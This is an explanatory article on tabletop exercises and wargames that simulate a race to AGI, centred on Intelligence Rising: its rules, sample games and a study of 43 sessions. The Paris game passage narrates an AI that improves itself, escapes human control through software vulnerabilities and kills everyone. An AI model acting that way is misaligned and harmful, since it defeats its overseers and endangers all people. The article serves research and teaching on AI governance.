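# Tabletop exercises that simulate a race to AGI

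## What a tabletop exercise on AGI is

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people take assigned roles and decide how to respond to a scenario as it unfolds. In exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, the players act as presidents, ministers, military chiefs and heads of AI companies. The scenario is usually a race in which each side is trying to build AGI or has just learned that a rival is close.

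Organisers ask people to act this out because nobody has observed the end of such a race, so there are no archives to study or retired decision-makers to interview. Political scientists who study nuclear war have a similar problem. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) presents games as a way to study rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), a review of that work, adds that games take a great deal of effort and that scholars should not use them where real-world data are readily available, which is not the case for the last stage of a race to AGI.

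Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that role-play has an advantage over a scenario written by a lone expert when the outcome depends on several parties reacting to one another, when nobody has a good list of the options, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. One person finds it hard to think through all those interactions. A race to AGI plausibly fits this description, which is a reason to try role-play but doesn't guarantee accurate results.

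These exercises also involve first-mover advantage, a lasting lead in power for whoever reaches AGI first, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop them. Players have a reason to hurry if they believe the first-mover advantage is large, and to slow down if they fear loss of control. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, so the organisers have to decide, in the rules or through the session leader's judgement.

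They also have to decide what counts as AGI, and not all choose the same threshold. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, prefer the term "radically transformative AI" (RTAI) for the most advanced level in their exercise, Intelligence Rising. RTAI would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did, and plain "transformative AI" about as much as electricity did.

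### One turn, from briefing to debrief

In an invented turn set in 2029, four teams sit at separate tables: the US government, the Chinese government, an American AI company and a Chinese one. The facilitator, who leads the session, announces that the American company has a system that can do most of its engineers' work, and that last turn the two governments agreed to freeze larger training runs for a year. The teams have twenty minutes to talk among themselves and with each other, then each hands in its actions, some public and some secret. The player acting as US president publicly offers money for joint safety research, but secretly tells the American company to go ahead with its next training run at a military site. Secretly breaking an agreement like this is called defection.

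The facilitator puts the chance that Chinese intelligence finds out at 30% and declares that a one, two or three on a ten-sided die will mean discovery. The die shows a seven, so the Chinese team hears only about the research money. The American company learns privately that its training run succeeded. The next turn starts a year later, in the world that these actions have produced.

Adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions. In the invented turn, it mixes judgement (the 30%) with chance (the die). If the facilitator had put the odds of discovery at 80%, the same move by the president's player would probably have led to a diplomatic crisis. Organisers can limit this discretion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe matrix games, in which a matrix helps the facilitator score an action by the resources behind it. They also describe "white cells", people who take part only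 as adjudicators, which help when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Tecott still worries about adjudication because adjudicators often work quickly and out of sight, with teaching or research aims of their own, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want.

The early AI exercises that Avin and colleagues ran worked much like the invented one. A run (one group playing an exercise once) typically had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated, chose private and then public actions, and heard a "world update" from the facilitator, who decided what had happened, sometimes using a random number generator.

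A debrief followed the game. The facilitator revealed whatever was still hidden, and the players assessed how well their roles had met their goals, said what had surprised them and recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. In the invented game, the Chinese team would now learn about the secret training run, and somebody would ask the president why she ordered it. In *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) reported that practically everyone who had tried such games thought the debrief was perhaps their most valuable part. But he advised against relying on a debrief held immediately after the game, because players needed time to come out of their roles.

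Outsiders usually learn about a run from an after-action report, the organisers' written summary of what players discussed and recommended. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, told Jonathan Movroydis in an interview that American military games of the 1960s often left verbatim notes because the control team included a stenographer. Later reports are mostly polished summaries without the underlying record, and their writers have the sponsor in mind. Because these summaries contain only what the organisers thought worth writing down, it is harder to learn from them why a player did something.

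### Formats and purposes

People use "wargame" loosely. In her academic work, Schneider requires a wargame to have human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, but she told Movroydis that the historical games in her archive do not fit such a neat definition. A wargame need not involve a war, and many tabletop exercises on AGI would meet her four conditions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games by how much time they take. A decision game lasts an hour or two. Players read a prompt, say what they would do, and explain their reasoning. Often there is no adjudicator, because the answers are used for discussion and do not change the scenario. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, and the players' choices change what happens next, usually with a single facilitator keeping track. A full-scale wargame runs for several days, occasionally more than a week, and can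 need a year of planning and a staff of adjudicators, facilitators and note-takers. The longer formats explore a complicated situation in more detail, but they take days that senior officials can rarely spare, which partly explains why those officials more often play the shorter games about AGI.

Purpose matters at least as much as length. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, distinguished four purposes for policy games in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The illustrations from AI here are invented:

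- **Exploring a system.** The organisers want to draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. They might seat chip engineers beside diplomats and note which consequences of an export ban each group expects.
- **Comparing conditions.** They look at how decisions differ when circumstances do, for instance by running a scenario once with China six months behind the United States and once with the two level.
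- **Finding new options.** The players look for courses of action that break with current policy, such as a way to verify a freeze on training that no government has yet proposed.
- **Evaluating players.** The organisers judge what the players did against a standard fixed in advance, say whether a crisis team warned its allies before acting.

Games designed around broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while those designed around focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*.

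All four of Bartels's purposes involve collecting information from the players, whereas a teaching game mainly gives them information. An article in Lawfare includes both kinds of use, naming teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargames. A teaching game is judged by what the players know when they leave. In an article on games in military education, Bartels warns that players in open role-plays may learn wrong lessons that the play strongly reinforces, so instructors need to correct them afterwards.

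The two aims can require different designs. As Tecott points out, someone who wants players to come away more worried about nuclear escalation may build a different game from someone who wants to find out what causes escalation. Likewise, a facilitator who hopes officials will take loss of control of AI seriously has good reason to let it happen in the game. This may be excellent teaching, but a count of how often AI escaped in such games would mostly reflect the facilitators' intentions. The caution applies to many of these exercises because they serve both aims at once. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise but also draw lessons from it about possible futures.

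### What a player's choice expresses

The player who broke the freeze as president may have done what she herself thought wise, in which case her choice is evidence of one person's preference for racing. She may instead have thought it a mistake but believed that a real president would do it, in which case her choice is a forecast, and only as reliable as her knowledge of presidents. Or the game's rules may have encouraged it. If the first team to AGI wins, or if play stops in an hour so that nobody has to live with a broken treaty, defecting is a good way to play the game, and is weak evidence about either her or any president.

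Organisers can use their instructions to clarify whether a move is a forecast or a recommendation. In a game that RAND's social scientists played in the 1950s, every team except the American one had to act as it judged its government really would. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early political games, calls this a "predicted strategy". The American team could pursue whatever strategy it judged best, without having to follow any administration's foreign policy. A Soviet move in that game was therefore a forecast, while an American move might be a recommendation, although the same record included both. Bloomfield described a similar option, in which the organisers let one team play an "optimal" strategy instead of a realistic one.

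In the early AI games, Avin and colleagues asked players to pursue their roles' goals within real-world constraints, but without being too conservative. Roughly one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10% likely. This was meant to produce unusual futures, which makes sense for exploration, but it also means that a surprising move in one of those games may be neither what the player wanted to do nor what they thought was most likely to happen.

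Even players who sincerely try to forecast may do it badly. Bloomfield doubted that "culture-bound Americans" would react as foreign governments do, and suggested bringing in nationals of the countries concerned. An observer also cannot infer a player's politics from how they play a role. Bloomfield once saw a strongly anti-American foreign student play the US Secretary of State and act responsibly when the crisis came.

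There are partial remedies. Bloomfield wanted each team to write down its goals and its reading of the situation before play began, so that the post-mortem could compare these with the team's moves. Tecott discusses running a game repeatedly while changing one element, which can show how much that element affects players' choices. If changing the rules led the president to cooperate instead of defect, that would be good evidence that the rules had mattered. As early as 1964, Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* examined how the structure of RAND's crisis games affected decisions, and compared those decisions with the ones people make in real crises. None of these methods gives access to a player's motives, and debriefs are also limited because people are often poor at explaining their own decisions.

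### From Cold War games to AI

Officials acted out international crises well before anyone worried about AI or nuclear weapons. Bloomfield traces political games to the German military academy of the early 1930s, where officers, politicians and businessmen played through a conflict with Poland, and to Japan, where players in the summer of 1941 rehearsed the coming attack on the United States.

The American tradition began at RAND in the mid-1950s with two rival "Cold War Games". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts that RAND's mathematicians built theirs first and hoped it would become a way to test strategies. Over two weeks, the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. Adjudication mostly meant looking up outcomes. For example, the target of a hydrogen-bomb attack lost half its capital and 30% of its population, provided that nobody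 had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgement in building the model, not in playing it.

RAND's social scientists thought this absurd because they believed politics, culture and psychology could not be reduced to numbers. Their own version, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, put area specialists in the roles of governments and let them try anything the referees did not find unreasonable. A separate "Committee on Nature" supplied events no government controls, such as famines, popular disturbances and the deaths of important people. The fourth round took up most of April 1956 and included three senior officers from the State Department. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, RAND's own account, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) considered the method useful for teaching,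 trying out a strategy before it was tested in reality, and finding new research questions.

This freer version was the one that spread. A RAND researcher took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Bloomfield directed a three-day game in 1958 about a coup in Poland, with ten teams of senior scholars and officials. From 1962 to 1967 the US government ran the Sigma games on Vietnam. Schneider told Movroydis that generals, colonels and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and sent recommendations to a more senior group, which in 1964 included the national security adviser and the director of the CIA. A control team decided, among other things, how well the bombing was working and what the American public thought of it. Facilitators of AGI exercises now make similar rulings about AI.

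The first exercise in the series that led to Intelligence Rising took place in July 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit it to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Cold War games seem to have influenced it through the general literature on wargames, which the designers of Intelligence Rising studied, more than directly. Play in the first two years was entirely open. Participants chose their own roles, did whatever they could think of in the time available, and relied on the facilitator's view of how AI and world politics would respond. By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, and had begun to add fixed roles, dice and a set order in which technologies could arrive, because open games varied so much that patterns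 were hard to find.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The stated purpose is to prepare these people for disruption from advanced AI and to test strategies.

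## How Intelligence Rising is played

Intelligence Rising leaves politics and diplomacy open-ended, as the early role-plays did, but has fixed rules for AI research, what each team can spend and how the game ends. According to *Intelligence Rising*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and games often span ten to fourteen years, reaching into the 2030s.

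### One turn

Players usually form four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. The first structured version had eight roles. The American and Chinese teams each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a large Chinese technology firm) each had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory. Each player received a sheet about their character and another about their organisation. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president can do, but knew much less about what the head of an AI laboratory can do.

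Each turn starts with negotiation within and between teams. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, allows for four to six rounds of about half an hour each. When negotiation ends, each team must choose its policy actions and what its researchers will work on.

A policy action can be almost anything the players think of and the facilitator can judge. The Chinese team might propose a treaty or blockade Taiwan, and a company might lobby Congress or poach a rival's engineers. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, a limit that Gruetzemacher and colleagues say introduces an "attention economy". A government that uses both on a trade dispute and a domestic law can't also act against a dangerous research project that turn, even if it knows about the project. At least one of the two actions must be public.

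Teams back their actions with four resources, which the facilitator tracks as numbers. They use hard power for military action and soft power to shape public opinion, attract talent or push legislation. They use cyber power to hack other teams and defend against them, and their budget to hire researchers and build up the other three resources. A successful action can raise these numbers, so a team that invests early has more to use later.

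Research is more structured. Each team has "AI talent" points, which represent its researchers, and must assign all of them every turn. A team that wants to slow AI development therefore has to assign its researchers to other work, such as safety research. Teams can do their research openly or in secret.

All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves the choices at once. If the American team bans chip exports in the same turn as the Chinese team offers to share its safety research, neither can take its move back, and each must wait until the next turn to respond.

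The facilitator decides whether an action works by rolling several six-sided dice, counting each five or six as a success. A research project gets one die for each point of talent assigned to it, so a project with one point succeeds a third of the time. If one success completes a project, the chance of completing it is 56% with two points (1 minus two-thirds squared), 70% with three and 87% with five. Three points spread over three projects would then produce an average of one new technology a turn, compared with 0.7 if all three went to the same project. A team with time to spare does better by spreading its talent, but a team that must get a particular technology before its rival should concentrate its talent on that project.

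### The technology tree

The designers, not the facilitator, set the order in which AI can advance. They arranged AI research as a tree with four levels, and a team has to master earlier technologies before it can try for later ones. Each technology unlocks cards that the team can then develop. The slides show three sample cards for the first level of language technology. A general language model adds a point of talent, a product that continues a user's prompt adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Progress in AI therefore gives a team more of the resources it needs for further progress, so an early lead can grow.

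The tree ends in two forms of RTAI, which CSER defines partly by its practically irreversible effects. A team can aim for either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do what an AGI could, without any one system having general abilities or goals of its own.

The designers made the tree short enough that anyone who plays to the end sees transformative AI arrive within about a decade. Avin and colleagues called this rapid progress an assumption that is "in no way certain" and said they stressed this in every debrief. They chose it partly because role-play is good at exploring large changes and partly because it made the game more dramatic. The early tree also offered so many possible projects that players were overwhelmed and picked at random, settled quickly on something good enough, or headed for one distant technology.

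### Stability, elections and the final roll

The facilitator also keeps a score for global stability, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues start at 7 out of 10. It replaced a measure called "world chaos", which covered various harms from AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. Crises and reckless actions can lower stability. A collapse ends the game for everyone, so someone playing a company has as much reason to worry about falling stability as someone playing a president.

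Each turn covers two years, so the United States holds a presidential election every two turns. A team may spend a turn negotiating a treaty that the next administration doesn't want. Gruetzemacher told the news site Axios that who holds power in Washington tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

Two further checks concern the end of the race. The facilitator can hold an optional, secret check for defection, so teams relying on an agreement can't be sure that everyone is keeping to it. When a team completes AGI or CAIS, a final roll decides whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but even a team that has done a lot of it can fail the roll.

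The slides give two ways for a team to win:

- One of its resources (hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget) is three points above the next highest team's, and stays there for a full turn.
- It safely develops AGI or CAIS.

Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures, so a team can lose because of a gamble it opposed. The full-turn requirement gives rivals one chance to respond when a team pulls ahead. If the Chinese team reached seven points of cyber power while nobody else had more than four, the other three teams would have one turn to raise their own scores or lower China's. The slides list no way for all four teams to win together, which gives players a reason to compete whatever they think about real AI.

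### The Paris game

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Gruetzemacher moderated. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. The two nuclear powers were now close to war, and each team believed that reaching AGI first would bring it enormous wealth and power.

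A run of successful research then brought human-level systems within reach by 2027, according to the technology tree. That turn, no team put any resources into safety research. Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe would eventually happen, if a war didn't come first, and that the world might have a chance if they worked together. Because the teams distrusted each other's intentions and safety research was slow and expensive, they kept putting their resources into more capable systems.

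In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model began to improve itself, found software vulnerabilities that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with a new form of nanotechnology.

The last decision is a clear case of risk acceptance, in which players choose an action despite a known chance of catastrophe. The moderator had warned them, and the rules allowed them to spend on safety at any time. But TIME doesn't identify the team or report why it went ahead, so the choice could have been a preference, a forecast or just an attempt to win.

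We can learn much less from what happened after the decision. The rules make an unsafe transformative system a loss for everyone, and the moderator invented the escape and the nanotechnology to explain that loss. As TIME points out, the game's creators think that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they built this view into the rules. If they are wrong, the Paris ending has little to do with the real future. Gruetzemacher wanted to leave players with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That gave him some reason as moderator to let the game go wrong, though in Paris he also told the players how to avoid it.

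### A game with a treaty

Gruetzemacher ran another game online for five people, mostly from an AI safety training programme. It shows parts of the rules that hardly appear in the Paris account. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

The American team spent six game years negotiating a treaty. In the final version, all four teams agreed to stop most research on new AI capabilities and focus on safety. The United States would police Alphabet, and China would police Tencent. The teams had expected the treaty to halt capabilities research throughout the game, but it had no independent arbiter and companies that nobody was playing had not signed it, so the facilitator had those companies continue their research.

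Meanwhile, China's player had been using secret actions to build up cyber power since the first round. He had played before and asked for China because he expected the others to be cooperative and wanted to outmanoeuvre them. Once China came close to the three-point lead it needed to win, the American team told Alphabet's player that it would ignore it if he broke the treaty to develop cyber weapons. He took the chance to research human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. The American players were horrified, but they had already used both of their actions for the turn.

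He also did this research openly, which he regretted. He had wanted to keep it secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. Gruetzemacher thought afterwards that he should have let dice decide whether Alphabet could hide the project, but the move had caught him by surprise. With a clearer rule, or a few more minutes for the facilitator to think, the game might have gone very differently.

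China responded by attacking Alphabet with three points of hard power and seven of cyber power. This left Alphabet with one point of talent for its attempt at AGI, which failed. By then the Americans had elected a populist president, largely out of anger over the broken treaty. He answered the attack with strategic nuclear weapons. A Chinese-led coalition still gained a decisive lead in cyber power. China chose to develop CAIS rather than AGI and spent years checking that it was safe before deploying it. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, the system turned out to be safe, and China used it to establish its rule over the world.

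One of the American players later realised that he had kept switching between predicting what a real administration would do and playing an altruist who had ended up in government, so his side's treaty was partly a forecast and partly his own wish. He was also shaken by how readily he had backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI, even though he knew it might kill everyone, because it seemed better than letting China win.

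### How the design changed

The first role-play, in 2017, had three players and "did not end well", according to CSER. The free-form games that followed usually continued until RTAI appeared. A five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in late summer 2019 produced the tabletop version, which had four teams, two actions per turn and a technology tree. After a second workshop in February 2020, the designers turned to an online version and began testing it that April.

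The designers added victory conditions after the basic turn, in what CSER describes as a third phase of development. That phase also introduced online play, a simpler technology system and easier ways to resolve unusual actions. Players could now win outright, whereas earlier they had judged their success against their role's goals. The designers made these changes to keep the exercise focused on its main aims and make it easier to evaluate. In the second phase, they had already made sessions more consistent, and easier for less expert facilitators to run, by fixing the roles, resources and rules.

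In-person games resumed in 2022, and that year the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over developing and running the exercise. CSER lists five formats: an online game, a tabletop game, an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups, and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The free-form versions keep the open style of the early years, and senior people may play under looser rules than students do. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which gave policy some of the structure that research already had.

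Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024 and consider the game "largely consistent" across them, although some were played before the policy tree was added and some after. The sessions also include both online and in-person play, which may matter. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or start answering emails, and that people engage more when they are in the same room.

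Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, from March 2025, describes a version again played around a table with cards and dice. There were usually four teams, now including companies such as OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Google or another firm could join if there were enough players. A full game took four to five hours and a shortened one about three. The designers had tried hard to shorten it further, without success. The length is a real obstacle to reaching senior officials, and Gruetzemacher said he wanted to get the game in front of people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

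The designers don't seem to have published a new edition in 2026, but a documentary with the same name came out that year. The British Council's *Intelligence Rising* describes it as a 75-minute film by Elena Andreicheva about a wargame by the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner. According to Docville's *Intelligence Rising*, a film festival programme note, his players include generals, ambassadors and philosophers, and the scenario is set ten years ahead. Neither description connects Warner's game with the one from Cambridge and Oxford, so it is safer to treat them as separate. The film-makers are now raising money through a fundraising page, Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*, to run wargames for decision-makers in the United States and elsewhere.

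## What players did in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

The outcome of a single game, like the one in Paris, may depend on a few strong personalities or an unlucky roll. To find out what players usually do, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024, and published their conclusions in the journal *Futures* in 2025. They reported that players mostly raced, seldom agreed to slow down, and often cheated when they did agree. No team that was ready to deploy RTAI chose to wait because of safety concerns.

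### Who played

Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games for their own members.

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
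| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Students and trainees account for 19 of the 43 games, and AI companies for four. None of the clients was a government. A few officials may have played in one of the three games marked "other" or as guests of a think tank, but the appendix that lists the games gives only the type of client. The Paris game, which included former officials, isn't one of the 43. The only French game on the list was for an insurance company in December 2020.

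Serving officials have simulated the race in other exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started holding planning meetings in the White House Situation Room. Officials from several departments and agencies tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, partly by "playing them against each other". The details are classified and Sullivan wouldn't say how the exercises ended, so outsiders can't compare the officials' choices with those of the students and researchers who played Intelligence Rising.

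Many of the players knew a lot about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields, and in another 14, at least a couple of players belonged to one of these two groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It also means many players already had views about AI risk, especially as new clients heard of the game by word of mouth.

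The conference games had 20 to 60 players and the others 4 to 20, usually 8 to 12. Teams most often had two or three members, so two or three people usually decided what "China" did in a game. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were entirely online, and none took place in China. The facilitators describe their players as mostly younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America.

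Going by the list, 27 of the 43 games took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In those earlier games, especially in the opening turns, players worried about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and turned to catastrophic risks later. Players in more recent games already knew more about AI risk and spent more time on racing and coordination.

### How the facilitators reconstructed the games

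The evidence comes mainly from the memories of the three people who ran the games. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some games shared. After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form, describing the game from start to finish and ranking how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. The facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client. Otherwise they had to rely on memory, and the oldest games were almost four years old by the time of the study.

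Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't facilitated games, reminded each of the others of their own forms but nobody else's. Each facilitator then answered three questions alone: what decision-makers need to know, what kept recurring in the games, and how their own views had changed. Afterwards, they sorted their answers into groups together. Their agreement counts for more because they wrote their answers separately, but the three had been sharing observations for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections aren't independent.

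The facilitators give no tallies, only phrases such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority of games", which can't be converted into percentages. Dramatic games are also easier to remember than dull ones, so the three facilitators may somewhat overestimate how often wars occurred.

The facilitators also helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and interpreted what had happened. They write that they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They differed in how they handled some situations, including attempts to nationalise a company and the safety of an advanced AI system, both of which affect the findings below. But all the games, including the later ones, followed the same older core rules, because the study leaves out every game that used the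 policy tree.

### Companies, governments and blocs

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They poached each other's researchers and preferred projects that would increase their capacity for further research. Alphabet's players might open research centres in Europe and Africa, while Tencent's might fund university scholarships or recruit through the company's video games.

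Company players also spent a lot of time telling governments, including the one on the other side, how important AI safety was, while they put most of their own researchers on capabilities. When RTAI came close, they hurried to fill the gaps in safety research and encouraged others to do the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical. A kinder explanation is that a company can sincerely want safety research done but prefer that someone else do it, because the research benefits everyone but uses only the resources of the team that does it.

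In most games, the governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the two states raced directly, which often meant taking over a company because the best researchers worked there.

The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to merge. The American government, by contrast, had to bargain with its companies, which usually wanted something in return for their help, such as lighter regulation. Late in the game, these companies often had at least as much research capacity and ready cash as the government. They also deceived their government much more often than the Chinese companies did. In a typical American partnership, the company kept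 the final say on deploying RTAI and the state protected it with military force.

Part of this difference comes from the rulings of the facilitators, who treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West. If the American team tried it, the facilitators required extra dice checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. This may be a fair picture of American politics, but the games aren't evidence that nationalisation is harder in the United States, because the facilitators had already assumed that it was.

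The finding that governments can't keep up also partly reflects the game's design. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which players mostly didn't do. Even when companies were close to RTAI or to automating a large share of jobs, some government players were still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons. The global stability score typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that took strong action on AI safety in the early turns sometimes turned to other goals later.

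American elections made things worse. In the turn before a vote, the American team sometimes used its actions only to improve its party's chances. If the presidency then passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new team tended to drop existing agreements, and other teams stopped trusting the United States. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that real events showed the same sensitivity to changes of power, and that things were "really not looking good" for responsible AI development.

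Players differed a lot in how they portrayed a Republican president. The facilitators take this as a sign that nobody knows what such a president would do. But they also noticed that even American players weren't good at switching between presidents of different parties, so some of the variation could be due to poor role-play. It is hard to say how much.

### Theft, and attacks on the leader

Stealing AI secrets was among the most common things players did. They hacked rivals to get research results and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let anyone who has them run it. Some used older methods, such as bribing Chinese nationals who worked for Western AI companies. The thefts were often secret, and victims frequently found out only near the end of the game that years of work might have been for nothing.

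Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could try to catch up in AI by stealing from the other. Dice rolls determined the outcome, so a theft sometimes succeeded even when a company and its government had pooled their defences. A theft at the end of the last turn could leave both blocs able to deploy RTAI.

Several teams often reached RTAI together on the final turn. Each team rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe, and the rolls are independent, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A close race like this would end badly about half the time, even though each team's risk looks moderate.

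In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting RTAI. For example, China and Tencent might learn of Alphabet's project through spying or from its public research, then launch a joint cyber operation to halt it or steal the results. Some of these attacks came in games where neither government was much involved in AI. In those games, American companies tended to pull ahead while neglecting safety, and China sometimes responded with force.

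In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, deprived the teams of researchers and safety work, and gave whoever could still deploy RTAI a strong reason to rush.

The facilitators found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. Other teams can see an army growing, but a team can often build up cyber power in secret. Players also seemed to feel that a cyber attack broke fewer norms than a military one, which may be why they used cyber attacks so freely.

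In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because computing power had become so valuable. This set American companies back and damaged global stability, but it only slowed AI development.

Players chose freely to attack, and the facilitators say they became much more worried about a war over AI after watching the attacks. But the scoring gave the runner-up a reason to attack. A team that is about to be beaten loses whether its rival wins or the world ends, so it risks little within the game by attacking, while a real government would risk its country.

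### Agreements to slow down

The teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI together in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying or trying to defect. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research defected. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty that bars work on more advanced AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues that work.

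Treaties can fail often even when most players comply. Suppose a treaty has four parties and each independently has an 80% chance of complying. All four comply only 41% of the time, so the treaty fails more often than it holds. If each government firmly controlled its own company, only two parties would have to comply, and at the same 80% the treaty would hold 64% of the time. Something like this may explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation, together with international agreements, gave players their best chance. They add that deception sometimes destroyed even those arrangements.

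The secret question may also have encouraged cheating. A player busy with other things might not have thought of breaking the treaty until the facilitator offered the option.

In other games the teams raced until RTAI was close and only then began to negotiate. The facilitators saw this more often when they thought players were portraying the leaders of China or the United States more realistically. With little time left, the two states usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they did hurriedly draft an agreement, one side often defected, and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict.

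The agreements with the best prospects came from teams that recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several game years, and eventually signed a treaty with strict verification that covered companies as well as states. Few players prepared this way. For instance, teams rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories, although secret research was common and audits were one way to find it. Even when a treaty held to the end and nobody tried to cheat, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide the outcome. The roll represents the challenges of creating effective global governance and finding robust ways to make RTAI safe.

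In almost every game, at least one team promoted AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through the game. It might have done so because of a player's own beliefs or as a cynical way to gain soft power. This often helped but didn't guarantee a good ending, because one team can't make the others slow down.

### The decision to deploy

When a team was about to deploy RTAI, the facilitator nearly always told the team that it could wait. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many of these players had a background in AI safety or had argued for it in their roles throughout the game.

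This is the study's most striking result, and relying on facilitators' memories weakens it less than the others. Three facilitators might well misremember whether something happened in most games or in half of them, but they would be less likely to forget an ending as unusual as a team building RTAI and then refusing to use it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If facilitators offered teams the choice to leave RTAI unused in 40 games, and teams like these would accept 7% of the time, all 40 would decline only about once in twenty tries.

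The refusals are harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give the odds that each team faced. A team that had done a lot of safety research might have been accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a careless team might have been accepting 60%. They also don't record the teams' reasons, so these choices are as ambiguous as the last choice in Paris. A player who thinks that AI companies are reckless will naturally play a reckless company. Such players may be common in a group that worries about AI risk.

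The online game with the failed treaty looks like a counterexample, because China spent years checking that its system was safe before deploying it. That game may be one of the 43, since the list includes two remote games that Gruetzemacher ran for non-academic training groups. But by then China had a decisive lead in cyber power, so it risked very little by waiting. Its player had also followed a cautious plan from the start, rather than stopping a deployment because of an alarming discovery. The no-delay result is probably most informative about teams with a rival close behind them.

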